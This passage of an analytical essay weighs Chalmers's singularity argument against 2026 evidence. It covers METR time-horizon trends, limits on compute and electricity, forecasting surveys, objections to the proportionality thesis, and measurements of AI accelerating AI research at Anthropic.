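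METR says an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs. It found similar exponential trends in other domains, but with horizons of very different lengths, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. If the horizon for some kind of work is a thousand times shorter but doubles just as fast, it is ten doublings behind, or two and a half to five and a half years at METR's rates.

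That calculation needs a starting horizon. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's new tests of judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. We can't calculate a doubling time from a success rate of zero. Models may be improving steadily without any change in the score, as they did in arithmetic before they got whole answers right, or the rate may stay at zero until someone finds a new method. We can't tell which from the trend on programming tasks.

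Even within AI research, agents' success varies widely with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35 per cent of those that involved launching them, and 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

### Computing power, electricity, data and money

The trends also depend on inputs that have been growing exponentially. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill, 2025) reports that the computation used in notable training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. With better algorithms included, effective computation grows more than tenfold a year, in line with Genewein and colleagues' estimate. GPT-4 used between 100,000 and a million times as much effective computation as GPT-2, so at this rate another increase of that size would take around five years.

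Spending on AI hardware can't keep growing at its recent pace for another five years unless AI makes the world economy much larger. Genewein and colleagues estimate that this spending rises 2.5-fold a year, and The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* puts spending on data centres and chips in the hundreds of billions of dollars. If the industry spends $500 billion this year, five more years of growth at that rate would bring annual spending to about $49 trillion, or roughly two fifths of what the world now produces.

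Progress would continue even if spending on computing power stopped growing. On Genewein and colleagues' figures, cheaper hardware and better algorithms would still multiply effective computation by 4.5 each year, compared with 11.25 today. If each doubling of the horizon needs the same multiple of effective computation, the doubling time would lengthen from 131 days to about 211. The slowdown might be greater, since researchers need computing power to find better algorithms.

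Electricity may limit growth sooner. In 2025, Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute estimated that the largest training runs could each need 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030, and a large nuclear reactor supplies about one. A 2024 Epoch AI study ranked electricity as the tightest limit on training runs by the end of the decade, at about 2 × 10^29 operations, followed by the supply of chips, the supply of data, and signal delays within enormous clusters. That limit is around 200 times the roughly 10^27 operations of a large run in 2026, which leaves room for about three and a half more years of growth at 4.5-fold a year.

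Epoch AI also estimated in 2024 that developers would use up all public human text between 2026 and 2032. Developers can partly make up for this with text written by models and practice in simulated environments. For total AI, a more serious problem is the shortage of knowledge that nobody has recorded, which more text of the usual kind wouldn't supply.

Some of the recent speed may also come from a one-time change. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted in early 2026 that the trend would slow that year or the next, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable fraction of developers' computing. A company that raises this share from 1 to 50 per cent uses fifty times as much computation for reinforcement learning without buying more chips, but it can then only double the share once more. So far, the November figures show no clear slowdown. METR researchers who spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic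 also reported no evidence of significant bottlenecks to further progress there, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Exponential trends can last a long time when people keep finding ways around obstacles, as the chip industry did for more than fifty years.

### A decision to slow down

People might also choose not to continue. Chalmers counts unwillingness and prevention as defeaters, and in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, a leading AI company, proposed a mild version of both. He wrote in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly.

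Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) reports that Amodei hoped to gain "even an extra year or two" for work on safety before models reach critical levels of capability. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which Anthropic promised to do whatever others did. American companies would coordinate on safety standards, with antitrust waivers if necessary. Democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, so that China, for example, did not speed up while American companies slowed down. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, adds that Amodei suggested a possible "speed limit" on how fast AI systems improve AI, but did not want companies to stop training models.

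A delay of a year or two would matter to a forecast for 2028 but hardly to Chalmers's premise, which allows centuries. A one-year pause would make every date in the table a year later, while an agreement that permanently halved the rate of growth would double the remaining wait. Only a lasting refusal to build such machines would be a defeater of the whole argument, and Amodei wasn't asking for one. He thought not building the technology would either deprive humanity of its benefits or leave authoritarian powers to build it.

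AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed with the call, and that more than 1,000 employees of leading companies, including Amodei, had signed a petition asking the US government to help pace the development of automated AI research. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed the call. Joe Benton, who had just left Anthropic's safety team, wrote that many safety researchers feel their companies are trapped in a race, because if they stop, less conscientious people will take their place. As thezvi notes, Anthropic said in the filing for its stock-market launch that the call "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". In November both Anthropic and OpenAI released stronger models. So there is willingness to slow down, but little sign yet that anyone has.

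Trends are also hard to extend because people who believe a forecast can change what they do, and an alarming enough forecast might lead them to prevent what it predicts. Amodei told CBS News in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026) that exponential growth was itself a warning sign that the industry should slow down.

### The forecasting record

In his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, Herbert Simon again predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. They still could not in 1985, and Good's prediction of an ultraintelligent machine by 2000 also failed.

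Many recent forecasts have predicted too little progress. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post by a METR staff member, the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. The writer made forecasts for 2026 early that year and found within about a month that those for software engineering already looked much too conservative.

Another case is how well models answer without writing out intermediate steps. Using data up to April 2026, researchers predicted that the 50% horizon for such answers could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts GPT-6 Astra's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, so a single release in September roughly reached the level predicted for the end of the decade. The estimate is uncertain because Astra solved nearly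 all of the test tasks.

*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025, predicted slightly faster progress in places than occurred. On its steepest curve, models would reach an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025. When GPT-5 reached only 25 minutes in August, a commenter on tdo's post couldn't see how any model would be eight times better by December. No model was, but according to Naam's figures, Claude Mythos Preview reached about four hours in early 2026.

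These are a few well-known cases, and people tend to remember the forecasts that failed most badly. Simon and Good predicted that machines would match or surpass people across a whole range of abilities, and their dates were far too early, whereas the forecasts that proved too slow were about measured performance on particular kinds of task. The recent misses could therefore lead someone to expect faster progress on benchmarks without expecting machines to cover every human ability any sooner.

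### When the question changes the date

In the largest survey of AI researchers, the forecasts depended heavily on how the question was worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in January 2024, reports the survey of 2,778 researchers that the research group AI Impacts carried out in 2023. Some respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. Both groups were asked to assume that science continued without major disruption. The combined forecasts gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would reach this point for all tasks by 2047 and for all occupations by 2116.

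The gap of 69 years is hard to justify. An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task, they should be able to do every job. Several things may explain it:

- People asked about tasks may picture short, separate ones, and overlook the work of combining them.
- An occupation brings to mind things that people don't usually call tasks, such as taking responsibility or earning a client's trust.
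- The questions about occupations first made respondents think of specific jobs, including one that they expected to be among the last to go.
- Respondents may have been thinking about when society would adopt the machines, although the survey asked only about when they would be feasible.

Whatever the reason, the researchers' answers to the two questions did not reflect a single stable date. Their date for tasks was also 13 years earlier than in the previous survey, conducted only a year before.

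The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, used a demanding milestone, AI that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that this happens this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) in 2047. The assumption makes the dates earlier. For someone who thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that it won't happen this century, the overall median is the date by which they would put the chance at 62.5 per cent, rather than 50 per cent, under the assumption.

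Others expect dramatic events much sooner. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, as saying in November that the intelligence explosion seemed likely to come in 2027 after all. The article also reports that most people who worry about such risks expect them in a few years, not months, and that these people form a small circle, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions.

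Some of the gap between 2027 and 2050 is real disagreement, and some arises because the institute polled its panel in April and May, before Astra. But much of it arises because the forecasts use different milestones. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi distinguishes an AI that can fully automate AI research from one that can do all digital tasks, and gives the first a substantial but less than even chance of arriving in 2027. AI research is one field, with an unusual number of results that a computer can check. A machine could automate it completely and still miss the institute's milestone because it was worse than a good therapist at therapy. Some forecasts also include physical tasks. MacAskill cites a question on the forecasting site Metaculus that combined a two-hour Turing test with tests of robotics. In February 2025, the site's community had a median forecast of mid-2030.

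Few surveys cover the method claim directly. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked about it for a March 2025 report on the future of the field. Of 475 respondents, 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is evidence against the method claim but not against the continuation claim, since someone who thinks present methods will fail may still expect better ones.

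The survey also predates systems that arrived sooner than many forecasts predicted, and the meaning of "current approaches" changes over time. Training models to reason at length was new in late 2024 and is routine now. If developers keep adding methods like this, such as one that lets a model go on learning after release, machines could reach human level even if the respondents were right about scaling.

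## Would greater-than-human intelligence follow from human level?

Chalmers thinks that machines more intelligent than any person would follow human-level machines within decades, and that superintelligent machines would follow within decades after that. The first claim is much easier to defend than the second.

### The extension premise

The first step is the extension premise. Chalmers derives it from three claims:

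1. If people create human-level AI, they will do it by an extendible method.
2. If they do it by an extendible method, they will soon be able to extend that method.
3. Extending the method will produce an AI more intelligent than any human.

The argument depends on the first claim. The second and third add almost nothing, because an extendible method is by definition easy to improve.

Some ways of making an intelligent being are not extendible, meaning that improving the method doesn't produce greater intelligence. Parents produce human-level intelligence by having children, but they can't make a child a genius by getting better at conceiving. Brain emulation may have the same limitation. Once a copy behaves like the original person, a better scan only makes it more like that person. Chalmers still expects emulation to help, because researchers could modify the copies or use them to learn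 how thinking works, and so find an extendible method.

Machine learning looks extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. In chess and Go, programs kept improving past human level. Language models might be more limited, because they start by imitating what people write, and a perfect imitator of people is no better than they are. Automatic checks remove this limit for mathematics, since a proof is rewarded for being correct, whether or not anyone has written it before. The limit may remain where people have to judge the results. Rewarding a model for advice people like does little to teach it advice wiser than its judges can recognise. The same method could therefore be extendible for some abilities and not for others.

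Chalmers admits that human intelligence might happen to be at a peak with no easy path to anything higher, or that we might be able to create intelligence only up to exactly our own level. He finds neither very plausible, and either would be quite a coincidence.

### Faster machines, more copies and shared knowledge

Developers could also get more out of a human-level machine without making it any cleverer. They could run it faster, run many copies, or let the copies share what they learn.

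Chalmers doesn't count speed alone as intelligence. Toby Walsh makes the same distinction in his 2017 article *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, noting that a dog with a faster brain still wouldn't play chess. But speed could matter more in a machine that already thinks at a human level. Replying to critics in 2012, Chalmers imagined a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses did over five years in the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. He thought it would be at least as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs, even if its ideas were no better than the geniuses' ideas.

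Adding copies of a system also increases the amount of work done rather than the system's intelligence, and the work usually grows more slowly than the number of copies. A thousand copies can check a thousand files at once, but they can't finish a chain of reasoning a thousand times sooner if each step depends on the one before. The difference between more work and more intelligence matters less under Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence, which compares a system with tens of thousands of experts working for ten years. A large enough group of fast, well-coordinated copies might meet that definition.

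Sharing knowledge comes closer than speed or copying to making each machine more intelligent. If one copy learns to diagnose a rare disease and developers train the next version on its experience, every later copy gains that ability. Speed and copying only multiply abilities that a system already has. For example, if a machine can't tell two bird calls apart, a million copies of it can't either. Speed and copying therefore wouldn't turn partial AI into total AI.

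### The amplification premise

The second step, from greater-than-human AI to superintelligence, is the amplification premise. Chalmers bases it on Good's idea that a better designer can design a still better one. If the first AI more intelligent than its creators exceeds them by δ, and each generation can create a successor at least δ more intelligent than itself, enough generations will lead to superintelligence. To ensure that the steps add up, one can treat δ as a percentage and define superintelligence as some fixed multiple of human intelligence, say 100 times.

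The argument rests on the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose that the first generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than its creators. If the thesis is true, the next will gain 10 per cent as well, and so will the one after that. If each gain is instead half the last (10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5 and so on), the final level relative to the start is

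1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21

The series goes on forever, but the machines' intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent above its starting level. The table, which sets the creators' intelligence at 100, compares these cases with a milder decline, in which each gain is nine tenths of the last.

| Generation | Gain stays at 10% | Gain falls by a tenth each time | Gain halves each time |
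|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 120 | 116 |
| 5 | 161 | 148 | 121 |
| 10 | 259 | 188 | 121 |
| 50 | 11,739 | 264 | 121 |
| Limit | None | 265 | 121 |

With constant gains, the machines pass 100 times the original level in the 49th generation. With gains that fall by a tenth each generation, they never reach three times that level. Faster generations would only bring them to the same ceiling sooner.

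Shrinking gains don't always imply a ceiling. If successive generations gained 10 per cent, then half of that 10 per cent, then a third of it, a quarter of it and so on, the total would eventually pass any level. But it would take more than 600 generations to double, which in practice might be hard to tell from a ceiling.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that exponentially shrinking increases in intelligence reach a limit. Chalmers replied that his argument specifies a minimum increase δ for every generation. This answers the objection logically, but leaves open whether real machines would achieve that minimum each time. Chalmers called the proportionality thesis the key issue and regretted that none of his commentators had concentrated on it.

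His evidence for the thesis is thin. He compares Alan Turing with an average person, and suggests that a fairly small advantage in design ability let Turing design a computer when the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is one observation from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that returns stay high over many generations. Thorstad adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than him but much worse at designing computers.

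Chalmers also reports a parody from a teacher in one of his audiences. A superteacher is a teacher who surpasses every existing teacher at all teaching activities. Training teachers is one of those activities, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this to happen, because a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and human brains limit how far the process could go. AI design may well be different, but this still has to be shown.

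### A version without a measure of intelligence

Measuring intelligence in percentages requires a scale, and there is no agreed scale for both people and machines. If an index of intelligence rises by 10 per cent each generation, its logarithm rises by a fixed amount, so the logarithm's percentage gains shrink. The same machines would then satisfy the proportionality thesis on the first scale but not the second. Chalmers therefore restricts the argument to scales that fit our ordinary judgments reasonably well, though many different scales would do so.

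He also gives a version that needs no measure of intelligence at all, only three assumptions about particular abilities:

1. Some ability G amplifies itself, meaning that increases in G bring at least proportionate increases in the ability to create systems with G.
2. People can create systems with more of G than they have themselves.
3. Some ability H that we care about is correlated with G, so that a large enough increase in G can always produce a certain small increase in H.

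G might be programming ability and H some kind of reasoning ability. If better programmers can build proportionately better programmers, G will grow explosively and H will grow with it.

The correlation can be indirect. Chalmers doubts that skill at design goes with happiness, for example, but it might go with skill at creating happy systems. Similarly, a machine wouldn't have to be good at comforting people to build one that was. It would still need a way to tell whether its attempts had worked, and developers lack this for many human abilities.

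This version survives Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection to a single scale, but its conclusion is only that there would be an explosion in G and in whatever is correlated with it. An ability that isn't correlated with G, directly or indirectly, could stay below human level throughout, and the result would be an extremely powerful partial AI.

### Harder ideas, bottlenecks and physical limits

Thorstad is willing to assume that machines will come close to human intelligence. He doubts only that their intelligence would then grow explosively for long enough to far exceed that of people.

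His first main reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easily caught fish go first. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it produced less than one. Chips improved at a steady rate from 1971 to 2014, but research productivity fell eighteenfold, and the industry made up for it with far more people and money.

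William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse answer this kind of objection in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They argue that human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, whereas that of AI systems could grow about 25-fold a year. A single year of such growth would more than offset the eighteenfold fall in the productivity of chip research. This is a strong reply for a few years of progress, but faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster, and research needs more than thinking.

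That second weakness leads to Thorstad's point about bottlenecks. If a fraction f of some work becomes s times faster and the rest doesn't change, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If nine tenths of the work became ten times faster, the whole would go only 5.3 times faster. Even if that nine tenths took no time, the whole would go only ten times faster. In AI research, the slow remainder could be training runs, chip factories, or people deciding what to try next. MacAskill and Moorhouse can reply that a bottleneck sets a limit only until someone widens it, and that clever machines would work on that too. Thorstad would answer that one bottleneck that is hard to widen is enough to slow everything down.

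His third concern is physical limits. When he wrote, the smallest transistors were already only about ten times as wide as an atom, and circuits overheat when too much power runs through them. These limits make it harder to build better chips, just as limits on electricity make it harder to do bigger training runs. But they don't cap machine intelligence near the human level, since a human brain runs on roughly the power of a light bulb.

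Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. In chess and Go, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear increases in Elo rating, the standard measure of a player's strength. But Elo is a logarithmic scale. A 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in those odds. It is hard to say whether Elo or the odds of winning is the better measure of intelligence.

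Thorstad invited his opponents to find a measure of performance that grows exponentially, and METR's time horizon is now one. On METR's trend of doubling every 131 days, it grows about sevenfold a year, while effective computing power grows about elevenfold on Genewein and colleagues' figures. So Thorstad is right that the returns are less than proportional, at least by this measure, but they are much better than he suggested.

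He concedes that harder ideas may not greatly hinder research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge. His objections therefore do little to weaken the extension premise. They count mainly against superintelligence, and even there their strength depends on how fast one expects it to arrive. He calculates that intelligence that doubled every two years would grow a thousandfold in twenty years. He considers this too slow for an explosion, but it would easily satisfy Chalmers's "within decades".

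### Walsh and Prinz

Walsh accuses believers in the singularity of confusing the intelligence to do a task with the ability to improve one's intelligence at it. For example, a brilliant violinist may have no idea how to build a better violinist. This is a strong objection to Good's informal argument, and Thorstad makes a similar point in a remark about Turing's contemporaries. Chalmers's version without a measure avoids the objection, because G can be the ability to design AI systems. But that version requires evidence about AI design in particular, and high scores on general tests don't provide it.

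The philosopher Jesse Prinz objected that if superintelligent beings are likely to arise, they will probably run enormous numbers of simulated worlds, and most beings like us will live in simulations. He suggested that our creators would then probably destroy us before we built anything that could threaten them. Chalmers replied that the creators would probably leave most simulations running unobserved, as scientists do now, and that an unobserved simulation poses little danger to the people running it.

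Prinz also mentioned more ordinary ways we might destroy ourselves, such as disease or weapons. Chalmers accepted this, because he claims only that superintelligence will come if there are no defeaters, and such disasters are defeaters. Prinz may have given a reason to doubt that superintelligence will arrive, but not that people or machines could build it.

### AI that does AI research

When Chalmers and his critics were writing, no machine contributed much to the design of its successors. Several now do, so there is some direct evidence about how much improvements in AI systems help in building better ones.

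Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in May 2026 the company's model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the real gain.

Models have also been tested on research itself. In one test, a model has to make a small training program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. In a more open-ended project, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers had closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible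 result. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. But people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments at which a researcher had made a wrong choice, and asked models what they would have done. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's 51 per cent of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64 per cent for Mythos Preview. The comparison is unfair to people because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researchers had chosen badly, though the improvement between models is encouraging.

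These all measure parts of the work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used the company's internal data to examine whether the work as a whole was going faster. It measured progress with an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. According to passages quoted in The Indian Express, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the cause, and tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026. If so, Anthropic would have been progressing only about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

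There are several reasons not to rely too heavily on the 1.9:

- Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included.
- The philosopher Toby Ord also gets about 1.4, by treating Mythos as a one-off jump from an unusually large training run, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems).
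- Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the acceleration is clear only when one includes models that Anthropic hasn't released.
- Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers.

METR says that other evidence made it more confident, but Anthropic redacted most of what the team found informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that publishing what drives the speed-up could show others how to go faster. The motive is reasonable, but outsiders still have to take a lot on trust.

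Progress can also speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found an acceleration of 90 per cent in April 2024, which roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. AI contributed far less to research at that time than it does now. So a faster pace doesn't by itself show that machines are improving machines, which makes METR's redacted evidence about causes more important.

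### From faster research to an explosion

Suppose that AI really has doubled the pace at Anthropic. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why it must then have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Progress comes from both better algorithms and more training computation. The growth in computation hadn't accelerated, so algorithms had to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, a simple model is

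rate of discovery = √(labour × experimental computing)

With the same amount of computing, making two to three times as many discoveries would take four to nine times as much labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones faster, so Cotra estimates that it would take roughly ten times as much labour. She compares this to giving every researcher ten days of work for each day that passes in the rest of the world.

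Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure, reporting that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. But such reports are weak evidence, so the agreement with Cotra's rough estimate may be luck. When the company relied on an earlier staff survey, METR (2026) replied that little could be learned about risk from the results, partly because people answer such questions so inaccurately.

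Her model supports both sides of the argument about proportionality. AI has apparently provided an enormous amount of extra research labour, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expected. Yet a roughly tenfold increase in labour only doubled the pace, the kind of diminishing return Thorstad had in mind. Doubling the pace again would take more than a further fourfold increase in labour, unless computing for experiments also grew faster.

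The proportionality thesis also requires each better model to increase the pace of progress again. If AI doubled the pace once and then gave no further boost, progress would be twice as fast, but there would be no explosion. METR thinks that AI's contribution has been growing and found no clear bottleneck ahead. Cotra notes that a naive extrapolation would bring superintelligence within a year. But a year of data from one company covers only a short stretch of the curve, and Thorstad's complaint about the Turing example applies to it too, though much less severely.

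### What still needs people

By August 2026 Claude was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research work from start to finish, up from almost none earlier in the year, according to 80,000 Hours. People still supervised it. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's finding that AI working entirely by itself could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training.

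Anthropic says that people are still better at choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. This judgment could be a lasting bottleneck. If it takes up 5 per cent of the work and AI can't speed it up, research can become at most 20 times as fast, however good machines are at everything else. The company replies that most progress comes from trying many small improvements rather than from rare insights, and that judgment may be another ability that models lack for a while and then acquire. Its own test of next steps gives limited support to the claim about judgment.

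Anthropic's official statements are also cautious about what its current models can do. Its safety policy includes a threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November in which Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, judging by "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, the company had said, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

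According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Dario Amodei wrote on 30 November that AI could not yet build its own successor but might be able to soon. Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. The wait slows this cycle only slightly, because a new model takes months to develop.

### Why superhuman AI need not wait for total AI

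Chalmers pointed out in 2010 that machines could start to improve themselves before they match people at everything, not only after they surpass them, as in the usual story. A system well below human level overall might still be able to design a better system, which could in turn design a better one. He thought this was possible in principle, but it wasn't obvious to him that any such system would exist.

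The systems of 2026 make it much easier to imagine a machine that has the ability that matters for amplification without reaching human level across the whole range of abilities. These systems are still partial AI, with poor lasting memory and weak perception, yet they already do a substantial share of the work of AI research. A savant system could become far better than any person at designing AI while still being worse than a child at counting mugs in a photograph.

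To get machines beyond human level, people might only have to build a good enough AI researcher, which could then help them develop the remaining abilities. Someone can therefore expect such machines without believing that people, working alone, could find a way to give a machine every human ability. A person who doubts that developers could ever solve lasting learning by themselves may have less doubt that they could do it with a million tireless AI assistants.

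But the assistants would need to know when they had succeeded. They could try thousands of changes to a training program overnight, because a computer can measure the results. To find out whether a machine gives better advice about caring for an elderly parent, they would have to wait to see how real families fared, and thinking faster wouldn't shorten the wait. The loop is therefore likely to improve some abilities much faster than others, and machines could be far beyond people in mathematics, programming and AI research long before anyone could call them total AI.
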